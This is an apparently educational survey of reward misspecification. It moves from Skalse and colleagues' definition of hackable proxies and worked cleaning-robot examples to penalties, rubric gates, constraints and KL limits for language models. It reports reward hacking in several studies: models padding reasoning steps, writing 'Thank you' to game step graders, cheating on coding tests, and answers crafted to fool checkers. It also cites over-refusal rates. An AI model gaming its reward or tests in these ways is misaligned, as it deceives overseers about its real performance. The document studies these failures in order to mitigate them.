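A detector penalty is one more term in the reward. Designers usually respond to a loophole by adding a term for whatever the agent neglected or by changing the weights. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows when a reward is completely safe to optimise.

They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. If $J$ stands for the expected return, a proxy is hackable when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

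$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Ties don't count, so an unhackable proxy may treat two policies as equal when one is really better.

### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1 point but the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans only the attic scores 1, and a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0, although its work is worth twice as much. Adding a term for the bedroom closes this loophole. The proxy still ignores the kitchen, but the kitchen is worth only 1 point, so a robot with a higher proxy score never does less valuable work than one with a lower score.

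Wrong weights can be harmless too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives 2 points for the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, and 1 point for the kitchen.

With those last values, adding a term can also open a loophole:

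| Rooms that earn 1 point each | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | No | The kitchen (3) is worth more than the other two rooms together (2.5) |
| Kitchen and bedroom | No | A higher score always means more valuable work |
| Kitchen, bedroom and attic | Yes | The attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen by 2 to 1 |

The owner wants a clean attic, so the new term has the right sign. Raising the kitchen's weight to 2 would close the loophole again.

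### Policies that choose at random

These repairs hold only for a robot that makes the same choice every time. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can follow any policy, including those that choose at random, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One gives every policy the same expected return, so an agent can't learn anything from it. The other ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The paper's abstract mentions only the first kind, but its theorem allows both.

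The reason is that the expected return is linear in visit counts:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the average number of times policy $\pi$ takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. If a robot follows one policy on a quarter of days and another on the rest, its visit counts and return are weighted averages of those of the two policies.

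In the house where each room is worth 1, the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. A robot that cleans every room scores 2 on the proxy and 3 on the true reward, and an idle robot scores 0 on both. A robot that cleans every room one day in six, and otherwise does nothing, averages a sixth of the full score on each.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the kitchen, every day | 0 | 1 |
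| Clean everything, one day in six | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The proxy favours the robot that does half as much good, so it is hackable after all.

The same construction works for other proxies. An unhackable proxy that isn't constant must share a best and a worst policy with the true reward, and a robot can mix those two in any proportion. The mixture that matches the kitchen-only policy's true return cleans everything on a third of days, while the one that matches its proxy return never cleans. Any mixture between them, such as cleaning everything one day in six, earns more proxy reward than the kitchen-only policy but less true reward. The proxy is therefore unhackable only if the two matching proportions are equal for every policy, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

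This short proof assumes that the robot picks a policy at random and follows it for the whole episode. Skalse and colleagues give a longer proof for policies that choose afresh at every step. They also show that the result still holds when considering only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. Both groups still contain policies with slightly different probabilities, which is enough for the proof.

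But if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. For example, a designer who picks one of 20 finished controllers has a finite set. A language model that samples its answers has infinitely many possible policies, because its probabilities can shift by any amount.

### How much a wrong weight matters

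A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it takes into account excellent behaviour that the agent would never discover. For example, a low score for solving climate change doesn't by itself make a dishwashing robot's reward dangerous.

The definition also doesn't account for the size of the loss. If every policy's proxy return is within 1 point of its true return, the policy with the highest proxy return is at most 2 points worse than the best policy, because its proxy return can be at most 1 point too high and the best policy's at most 1 point too low. Better weights can therefore reduce the possible loss even if some reversals remain.

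Leaving out a term can be much more serious. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that optimising a proxy with missing features can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The 2020 result assumes that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last and takes more resources to obtain.

In a simplified example, a robot divides 10 hours a week between cleaning, $c$, and repairs, $m$. The true reward is $\ln c + \ln m$, which falls without limit as either $c$ or $m$ approaches zero. The proxy multiplies $\ln m$ by a weight $w$, so it is highest when $m = 10w/(1+w)$.

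| Weight on repairs | Hours of cleaning | Hours of repairs | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 3.10 |
| 0.1 | 9.09 | 0.91 | 2.11 |
| 0.01 | 9.90 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0 (no term) | 10 | 0 | No lower limit |

Halving the correct weight lowers the true reward by only 0.12, but leaving the term out is disastrous. In a case like this, a designer should add the missing term even with only a rough idea of its correct weight.

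### What a weighted sum can't express

The logarithms in that example make each lost hour of repairs matter more than the one before. A plain weighted sum has a fixed exchange rate, so enough of one good outweighs any amount of harm. If a parcel earns 1 point and an injury loses 1,000, 1,001 parcels outweigh an injury. The tenth injury also loses the same 1,000 points as the first.

A designer can limit this by making the penalty larger than anything the agent could earn. If a robot can deliver at most 90 parcels in an episode and earns one point for each, a penalty of 91 means that no number of parcels makes up for an injury that is certain to happen. The robot will still accept a 1% risk of injury to deliver one extra parcel, because the expected penalty is 0.91, less than the point it earns. Forbidding all risk wouldn't work either, because the robot would have to stay in its dock.

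A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. Suppose a robot has three policies, each scored from 0 to 10 for speed and care. Policy A is fast and careless, B is moderate in both, and C is slow and careful.

```
Care
10 | C
 8 |     .
 6 |         .
 4 |         B   .
 2 |                 .
 0 |                     A
   +------------------------ Speed
     0   2   4   6   8   10
```

If speed has a weight of $w$ and care has a weight of $1-w$, then A scores $10w$, C scores $10(1-w)$ and B scores 4. At any weight, A or C scores at least 5, so B never wins. No other policy beats B on both measures, but B lies below the straight line between A and C, where the frontier of best trade-offs bends inwards (is non-convex). As the designer raises $w$ past 0.5, the agent switches from C straight to A. The designer might assume that the right weight is somewhere in between and keep looking for it.

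If only averages matter, the designer doesn't need B. A robot that alternates between A and C averages 5 on both measures, which is better than B's 4. But that robot is careless every other day, and someone who wants moderate care every day would choose B. The weighted sum gives the alternating robot 5 points and B 4 at every setting of $w$, so no choice of $w$ can represent that preference.

### Loopholes that appear as agents improve

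The theorem shows that loopholes exist, but not that agents find them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether they do. They built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability through model size, training time, action precision and observation noise. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Skalse and colleagues count reward hacking in five of the study's nine settings.

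Some of the flawed rewards gave a term the wrong weight, and others measured the wrong thing. In a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway, agents were rewarded for average speed, although the true goal was a short journey time. Agents with small networks let their car merge, but those with larger networks kept the average speed up by stopping it on the slip road, because merging would have slowed the cars already on the motorway, which outnumbered it.

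Suppose there are nine cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25 and the average across all ten is 22.5. The proxy, average speed, is therefore 2.5 metres per second higher when one car never arrives. Changing the weight on average speed wouldn't remove this exploit unless another term, such as a penalty for waiting, outweighed the gain.

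The change can be sudden. Skalse and colleagues describe how, in this study and in earlier work on Atari games, the true reward first rises with the proxy and then collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. A reward function that passes every test with a small model may therefore fail with a larger one.

Later studies have reported similar patterns, though direct replications with current systems are hard to find. The navigation agent found its turning exploit only late in training, and in CheatBench, older language models cheated less than current ones. But cheating rates varied widely among the current models, so capability can't be the only influence.

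*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, cites a proof by Khalaf and colleagues about using a proxy to steer a trained model's answers. As the proxy's influence grows, true performance first improves and then declines, so Khalaf and colleagues propose finding the point where the decline begins.

### Tuning weights by trial and error

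Designers usually find their weights by trial and error, as the teams in the driving survey did. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) examined how this affects the reward, using the food-and-water puzzle from Knox's lecture. An agent on a small grid has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. Food and water are in different corners. The agent can eat only if it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

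The reward has only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, yet more than half of the 30 experts got them wrong. Booth and colleagues found that experts tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time.

A reward function can rank states in a seemingly sensible order and still favor an agent that never eats. Suppose an expert gives 1 point for a step without hunger, 0.5 for a hungry step without thirst, and 0 for a step with both. An agent that seeks food has to walk back and forth between food and water. If 5 of every 20 steps are free of hunger, 7 are hungry but not thirsty, and 8 are both, it averages 0.425 points per step. An agent that stays at the water and drinks never eats, but it is thirsty only about one step in ten, so it averages 0.45. Lowering the middle reward to 0.4 reverses the ranking, with an average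 of 0.39 for seeking food and 0.36 for staying at the water.

A second problem was overfitting. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it does better than another reward under one learning algorithm or setting but worse across a wider range. By this standard, 68% of the experts overfit their rewards.

Booth and colleagues also compared 5,196 reward functions on the puzzle to see how widespread the problem was. They ranked the functions by how well agents did at the real task under different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. The rankings were largely uncorrelated across these settings. So weights that work well for one learner may work badly for another, and a designer who changes the algorithm or the discount factor should check the weights again.

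Published replications of this experiment with language models are hard to find, but the audit experiments on programming problems support the same conclusion. In those experiments, a larger deduction had little lasting effect when the algorithm divided each advantage by the spread of rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* partly addresses the problem with a score for how well a reward matches a person's ranking of outcomes, but the score can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

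### Extra terms for language models

Designers of language models face the same choices. According to Yang and colleagues, these designers often add rewards for a suitable length, the right format, a particular style, readable grammar or progress through the steps of an argument. When aims such as helpfulness and brevity conflict, most still combine them in a fixed weighted sum.

When a reward adds up the grades for each reasoning step, many weak steps can outscore a few strong ones. Ten weak steps graded 0.3 each total 3, while three strong steps graded 0.9 each total 2.7. Yang and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues identified such sums as a main cause of hacking when a model trains on step-by-step grades, and that using the lowest future grade instead greatly reduced it. By that measure, the weak argument scores 0.3 and the strong one 0.9.

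#### Penalties for format

In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) added two penalties to training on multiple-choice medical questions. The model had to write its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another. Sometimes it just stated the answer in the reasoning section, and sometimes it put its reasoning outside that section.

A correct answer in the right format earned 1 point. The first penalty, weighted 0.5, applied when the reasoning closely resembled phrases such as "the correct answer is". The second, weighted 0.3, applied when too many words came before the reasoning section. Tarek and Beheshti trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 questions from the same set and 200 from another.

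| Model and test | Violations without penalties | Violations with penalties | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same set | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen, other set | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama, same set | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama, other set | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The Qwen results are encouraging. Llama's are less clear, because with 200 questions, differences of 4 or 5 percentage points could be due to chance. Before any of this training, Llama broke the rules on 3% of questions from the first set, so the penalties removed only part of a problem that training had created.

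Most of the improvement probably came from the limit on words before the reasoning. In a separate breakdown, violations of that limit fell from 13% to 2%, while stated answers fell from at most 1% to zero. The measure used the same rules as the penalties, so it wouldn't detect a model that gave away the answer in different words. People preferred the penalised Llama model's answers to the untrained model's more than five times as often as the reverse, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the untrained model also lacked the rest of the training.

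#### Penalties for length

In *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model lists, in its own words, the emotions it recognises in a video. The model learned to write long lists because the accuracy score ignores synonyms, so a longer list has more chances to match the correct emotions and isn't penalised for repetition.

Lian and colleagues tried three length penalties, each of which multiplies the accuracy reward by a factor. With $n$ words in the answer and $k$ in the correct list, each factor is 1 when $n$ is no larger than $k$. The factors for longer answers are below, with an example where $n = 12$ and $k = 3$.

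| Factor | Value in the example | Score on the main test |
|---|---|---|
| $1/(n-k+1)$ | 0.10 | 67.60 |
| $k/n$ | 0.25 | 67.79 |
| $\log k/\log n$ | 0.44 | 68.05 |
| No penalty | 1 | 68.39 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, though the first also made the reward deteriorate during training. An earlier model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning scored 62.84, so the penalties preserved most of the gain. The small drop may not be a real loss, because the test uses the same kind of score that favours long lists.

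The factor $k/n$ makes guessing risky. Suppose the score is the share of correct emotions matched, and the model has matched two out of three with three words. A fourth word raises the reward from 0.67 to 0.75 if it matches the last emotion and lowers it to 0.5 if it doesn't. The model should add the word only if it is more than two-thirds sure of a match.

The third formula also has a flaw. Its penalty is the gentlest in the example, but it becomes the harshest of the three when the correct list contains a single emotion. In that case $\log k$ is zero, so any answer with two or more words earns nothing.

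Another way to discourage long answers is to use a discount factor below 1, which Yang and colleagues describe as largely unexplored for language models. Discounting also favours hasty answers. At a $\gamma$ of 0.999 per token (a word or part of a word), a 500-token answer that is right 60% of the time has an expected reward of about 0.36, while a 1,000-token answer that is right 90% of the time has an expected reward of about 0.33.

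#### Penalties with a floor

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) combined partial credit with two penalties. They trained models on a single contest problem, which was to count the pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The correct answer, 117, earned 1 point. For most other answers, a language model awarded credit for five milestones in the reasoning, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25.

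Later milestones earned more, to keep the model from stopping after the easy early steps. An answer lost 0.3 if it repeated earlier steps without reaching the correct result, and 0.5 if it had no final answer in the required box. The total couldn't fall below zero.

| Milestones reached | No faults | Repeats steps | No boxed answer | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
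| First 4 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| All 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

A model that leaves out the box already scores zero, so it can also repeat itself without a further penalty. It also earns nothing for progressing from the third milestone to the fourth. The walking robots whose reward couldn't fall below zero had the same problem, but it matters less here because boxing an answer is easy to learn.

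Another possible loophole in the recipe is that a model could write only 118, a near miss that counts one solution twice, and earn 0.6 by rule, as much as for all five milestones. This doesn't seem to have held the model back. The model, which has 7 billion parameters, started with the correct answer in 3.9% of attempts and reached over 85% with this reward, but it failed to learn when only the correct answer earned anything. A second version, which had first learned to avoid the correct answer, didn't recover under either reward.

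### Does each new term open a new loophole?

Yang and colleagues argue that every added shaping term gives the model something new to exploit, and that a reward for the final result alone is harder to hack. They don't test the claim, but some cases fit it. The navigation agent could collect points endlessly only because its designers had added a reward for turning towards the goal, and the attic term added to the cleaning robot's reward also opened a loophole.

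However, using fewer terms doesn't guarantee safety. The LeetCode models in the audit experiments had a simple reward for passing a test, and without audits they cheated in more than half of their programs. Not every patch leads to a new exploit, either. The length penalties stopped the padded lists, and the penalties for edited tests in Countdown-Code reduced cheating and led to more real solutions.

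The effect of an added term depends partly on whether it is a bonus or a deduction. A bonus gives the agent a new way to raise its score, possibly without doing the task. A deduction can't raise the score of any behaviour, but it can leave a different bad behaviour, such as undetected cheating or an empty answer, with the highest score.

Whether a penalty works also depends on how hard the intended behaviour is. A model that already recognises the emotions can easily write a shorter list, and moving its reasoning to the right section takes no medical knowledge, so even a small penalty can be enough. In the medical study, a correct answer that broke the first rule still earned at least 0.5, more than an honest wrong answer, but a correct answer that followed the rules earned 1. A programmer model that can't solve a problem has no easy alternative to cheating.

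Adding terms can also do harm without creating an obvious exploit. Lian and colleagues tested five rewards: accuracy, format, agreement between reasoning and answer, correct emotions in the reasoning, and a judge's opinion of how well the reasoning fitted the video. Accuracy and format together worked better than any single reward, but using all five lowered performance, which they attribute to interference between the rewards. The agreement reward could also contribute, since a model earns it in full when its reasoning and answer name the same wrong emotion.

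## What can replace a weighted sum?

A designer can keep the terms of a reward and change how they combine. In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one term can make up for a failure on another, and many small gains can add up to as much as one large one. Researchers have tried scoring only the best or worst step, cancelling the reward when a requirement fails, setting a limit on violations, and limiting how far training can move the policy.

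### Scoring the best or worst step

If an agent can collect reward by repeating something of little value, the designer can replace the sum over steps with the maximum or the minimum:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t \qquad R_{\max} = \max(r_1,\dots,r_n) \qquad R_{\min} = \min(r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

Repeating a step can raise the sum, but it leaves the maximum and the minimum where they were.

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) used the maximum to test whether a factory robot avoids people. The learning agent was a simulated worker, who had to find ways of walking that made the robot cause a collision. A collision earned 100 to 200 points, depending on speed, and ended the attempt. To guide the search, the worker also earned $e^{-d}$ points at every step while the robot was moving, where $d$ is the distance between them in metres.

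The agent often collected these small rewards instead of causing a collision. It walked in front of the robot until a laser scanner triggered an emergency stop, stepped aside to let it restart, and repeated this until the 30-second limit. Suppose there are 20 steps per second, and the robot moves during half of them while the worker is half a metre away. Those 300 steps earn about 0.61 each, or 182 points in total without discounting. A collision with both moving at half their top speed earns 125.

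Huck and colleagues first ended any attempt in which the worker spent too long in the scanner's range, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. They then gave a single reward at the end of each attempt, equal to the highest risk score reached. Near misses could now earn at most 1 point in total per attempt, and they found no more gaming. The new agent caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, up from 19, and its runs took 19% to 61% less time.

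The evidence comes from one case study of one robot. The agents tended to rediscover similar collisions, and the maximum gives no reward for finding a different kind. The maximum suits a search for the worst moment, but as a penalty it would not count any near miss except the worst.

#### Grading the steps of an argument

In language models, the repeated small rewards often come from a process reward model, a network that grades each step of a written solution. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined the sum of these grades with a reward for a correct final answer. The model learned to pad its solutions with needless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One padded solution had a return of 146, although no step could earn more than 1 and a correct answer earned 5.

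Researchers have tried two repairs, called Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each grade and sets anything above zero to zero, so an extra step can never add to the total. Delta gives each step its own grade minus the next step's grade, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full grade and the last step gets zero. If the first three of four steps have grades of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0. The total is 0.9, the grade of the first step, and it stays the same however many steps follow because the later grades cancel, much as the intermediate terms do in potential-based shaping.

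The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and summed grades | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and grades with Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and grades with Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer and grades with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because the model got worse after that. The repairs removed the damage, but the repaired grades added less than one percentage point to what the correct-answer reward achieved alone. Clip also has the bias of any step cost, since no step can earn anything and only the reward for a correct answer keeps the model from writing as little as possible.

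*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) values a whole solution by its lowest step grade instead of the sum of its grades. Every step through the worst one receives that lowest grade as its return, and later steps receive nothing. In practice, the method multiplies each grade by a weight that is close to 1 for the lowest grade and close to 0 for the others, so the rest of the training software can stay the same.

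The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. With summed grades, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 to about 30. Using the minimum grade instead raised the average to 49.3 without any correct answers, compared with 48.3 for a reward based only on correct answers. Combining the minimum with correct answers for a tenth of the problems gave 53.3.

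Most of that last gain comes from one benchmark, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four, the combined reward averaged 46.0, compared with 45.4 for the minimum alone. Two other models also scored highest with the combined reward, by 2 to 3 points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the overall gain suggests.

Using the minimum grade delayed gaming but did not stop it. In every experiment that relied on grades alone, the model eventually learned to write something irrelevant, such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. In the main run, this happened at training step 270. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the grading network, which reads from left to right and so cannot detect that no solution will follow. The minimum also favours short answers. If each step has a 5% chance of a bad grade, a ten-step solution has a 40% chance of containing one, compared with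 5% for a single sentence.

Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this in the main runs. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the grades, another model collapsed within five steps after the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions as correct. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the advantage of step-by-step grades is unclear in this kind of training, and that rewards for the final result sometimes work better.

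### Making some terms a condition

A minimum treats every step as equally important. If only some requirements are essential, the designer can turn those into gates. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward $r$ by the result of each check for a known exploit:

$$R = r \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_m$$

Each $s_j$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, so a single failure cancels the whole reward, however good the rest of the answer is. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed error of a listed kind similarly cancels the credit for both the final answer and the explanation.

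Both methods use a rubric, a checklist of criteria that another language model applies to each answer. Most rubric training adds up the points, which can conflict with the rubric's own rules. For example, the instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) define an item as essential if leaving it out makes the answer invalid. But the paper's standard reward is a weighted sum, so an answer can leave out an essential item and make up the points on other items.

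#### What a sum did to medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the damage by training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to answer medical questions and scoring its answers in two ways. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. A language model graded both.

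| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of all criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The grouped versions divide each checklist into a few parts, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding what the patient should do next. A part earns points only if the answer meets all of its criteria. A failure clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the part's points even if the answer meets every criterion.

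Suppose a part has three criteria of equal weight. One requires a correct decision, which the model makes 10% of the time, and the other two require standard reminders, which it can always add. Scored as a sum, the part earns an average of 0.7, almost all of it from the reminders. Scored as a group, it earns an average of 0.1. Raising the chance of a correct decision by 10 percentage points adds 0.03 to the sum but 0.1 to the group score, so group scoring rewards the improvement about three times as much.

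The study also found the fault before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and scoring them again. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer moved the reward by about 1 point, so the effect of the deletion couldn't be distinguished from that of rewording. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the reward. A designer can run this test with little effort on any reward that scores finished answers.

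A strict gate may not be essential. Giving partial credit within each group worked about as well (36.3), as did one overall score for the whole list. In all these versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

All of the trained models still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The reward still adds the groups' scores together, so extra material in one group can make up for a failure in another. The model trained with rewritten groups wrote 9,800 characters per answer, up from 3,000 before training. The study calls this a trade-off because the untrained model's cautious answers missed most of the checklist.

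*RUBAS* (2026), a reward for agents that use tools safely, has the same gap. Breaking a strict rule earns a penalty score in one category, but good scores in other categories can offset it.

#### Gates that stay shut, and gates that let cheating through

A gate can also control when an agent earns a bonus for useful habits. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a model to judge long reports and to look up evidence with search tools. The model earns a reward for using the tools only if its final judgment is correct. It searched too much without this condition, and too little when it was rewarded only for the final judgment.

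*What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise reports that a model stopped gaming its behaviour rewards once it could earn them only for correct answers. This gate worked because the measure of correctness gave partial credit, so a good share of attempts passed. If only 1% of answers pass a gate, 92% of groups of eight have no passing answers, and the model learns nothing from those groups. For a model that rarely passes, *What Broke & Why* suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

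Once a gate has closed, more failures don't reduce the reward any further, as with the floor under a walking robot's reward. A closed gate also turns a negative score into zero, so the ordinary reward has to be non-negative.

Gates depend on accurate checks, because an agent keeps the full reward if a violation goes undetected. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. An answer earned nothing if it failed one essential criterion or only partly met two. Across three training sets, these models averaged 77.7 to 78.2 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models rewarded only for the final answer. The method also changed the criteria and their scaling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect. In a separate test, the checker gave undeserved credit 18% of the time to answers written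 to fool it.

A gate that reduces the reward for suspicious answers, instead of always cancelling it, does less damage when the checker wrongly flags a genuine answer. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses such a gate. Among the answers with the highest original rewards, genuine ones kept 78% to 82% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%. Making the gate stricter improved the results at first, but eventually suppressed genuine answers too.

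#### Strict ordering

A designer can also rank the terms in strict order, so that the second term matters only when two policies tie on the first. If safety ranks above deliveries, no number of extra deliveries can make up for a higher risk of injury.

Taken literally, this makes the second term almost irrelevant. A robot would give up all its deliveries to reduce the risk of injury from 1 in a billion to 0.9 in a billion. In practice, the designer has to treat all risks below some level as equal, which amounts to setting a limit on risk.

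### Setting a limit on violations

A constraint separates the reward $R$ from the cost $C$ of violations. The agent should earn as much as it can while keeping the average cost at or below an allowance $d$:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

The usual method trains the agent on $R - \lambda C$ and adjusts the penalty weight $\lambda$ during training. After each round, with $\bar C$ as the measured average cost, the new weight is

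$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\bar C - d)\big)$$

The weight rises while the cost exceeds the allowance and falls while it is below. The number $\alpha$ sets how quickly it moves.

Suppose the warehouse robot gains 1 point from each shortcut and can take up to 30 shortcuts per episode, but the designer allows an average of 5. This example leaves out crashes. With $\alpha$ at 0.03 and $\lambda$ starting at 0, the first three updates might go as follows.

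| Update | Shortcuts per episode | Calculation | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 + 0.03 × (30 − 5) | 0.75 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.75 + 0.03 × (30 − 5) | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.50 + 0.03 × (2 − 5) | 1.41 |

After the first update, a shortcut still earns the robot 0.25 points, so it keeps taking them. After the second, each shortcut loses 0.5 points, and the robot almost stops. The weight $\lambda$ then starts to fall. If the robot keeps taking two shortcuts per episode, $\lambda$ drops below 1 after five more updates, and shortcuts become worthwhile again. Violations can therefore rise and fall repeatedly unless the updates are small. If training settles, $\lambda$ ends up near 1, the break-even penalty that the designer would otherwise have to calculate.

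*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) addressed the constraint violations that happen before training converges. Its method chose each policy update to keep the predicted cost close to the allowed limit.

#### Using up the allowance

A robot allowed 5 shortcuts has no reason to take fewer. Each shortcut earns a point, so the best policy under the constraint takes all 5 and scores 65, while a policy that takes none scores 60. The designer should set the allowance at a number of violations that is acceptable, not just lower than the current number.

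The constraint also applies only to the average. The robot can take 30 shortcuts in one episode out of six and none in the others. For a car, an average limit of \$100 of damage per trip permits one \$10 million accident in every 100,000 trips. A designer who wants to prevent such accidents has to limit their probability separately.

When crashes are rare, the updates can also move the penalty in the wrong direction. If the allowance is one crash in 100,000 trips and the designer updates $\lambda$ after every 10,000, a car that crashes twice as often as allowed will have no crash in about four out of five batches, and each of those batches lowers the penalty. A constraint also doesn't help an unskilled car learn to drive, because the car can satisfy the limit by staying parked.

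#### Four repairs for a language model

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied a constraint to language models that had already learned to game their reward models. They trained a new network to reconstruct the reward that would explain how training had changed a model's answers. They then split this reward into many small features and flagged those that were unusually active in known examples of gaming. This divided the reconstructed reward into a clean part, $R_{\text{clean}}$, and a flagged part, $R_{\text{hack}}$.

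They tested four ways of using the two parts:

- Clean reward: train the model on $R_{\text{clean}}$ alone.
- Fixed penalty: train it on $R_{\text{clean}} - \eta R_{\text{hack}}$, with a constant weight $\eta$.
- Constraint: maximise $R_{\text{clean}}$ while keeping the average $R_{\text{hack}}$ below a limit, typically 10% to 20% of its original level. The weight follows the update rule above.
- Distillation: sample several answers to each prompt, select the best one under the fixed-penalty reward, discard it if its flagged part is too large, and train the model to imitate the rest.

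The first two result columns below come from a test with a known true reward. The last column is the share of harmless requests that an overcautious model refused.

| Method | True reward | Proxy reward minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Clean reward | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Constraint | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
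| Distillation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

The constraint did about as well as the fixed penalty, so its main advantage is that the designer doesn't have to tune $\eta$. The designer has to choose the limit instead, and the model may keep gaming up to that limit. Beigi and colleagues say the limit is guaranteed to hold once training has settled, but the guarantee covers only the average of the features they flagged. Flagging them takes roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of gaming, so an exploit nobody has noticed stays in the clean part, where training continues to reward it.

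### Staying close to a trusted policy

The other repairs require the designer to know which behaviour to restrict. A limit on how far the policy can move doesn't. The designer chooses a trusted policy $\pi_0$, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and subtracts a penalty for departing from it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

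The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the trusted one would rarely give. The best policy under this objective multiplies the trusted policy's probability for each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the trusted model cheats in 1% of its answers, and cheating earns 1 point more than an honest answer.

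| $\beta$ | Share of cheating in the best policy |
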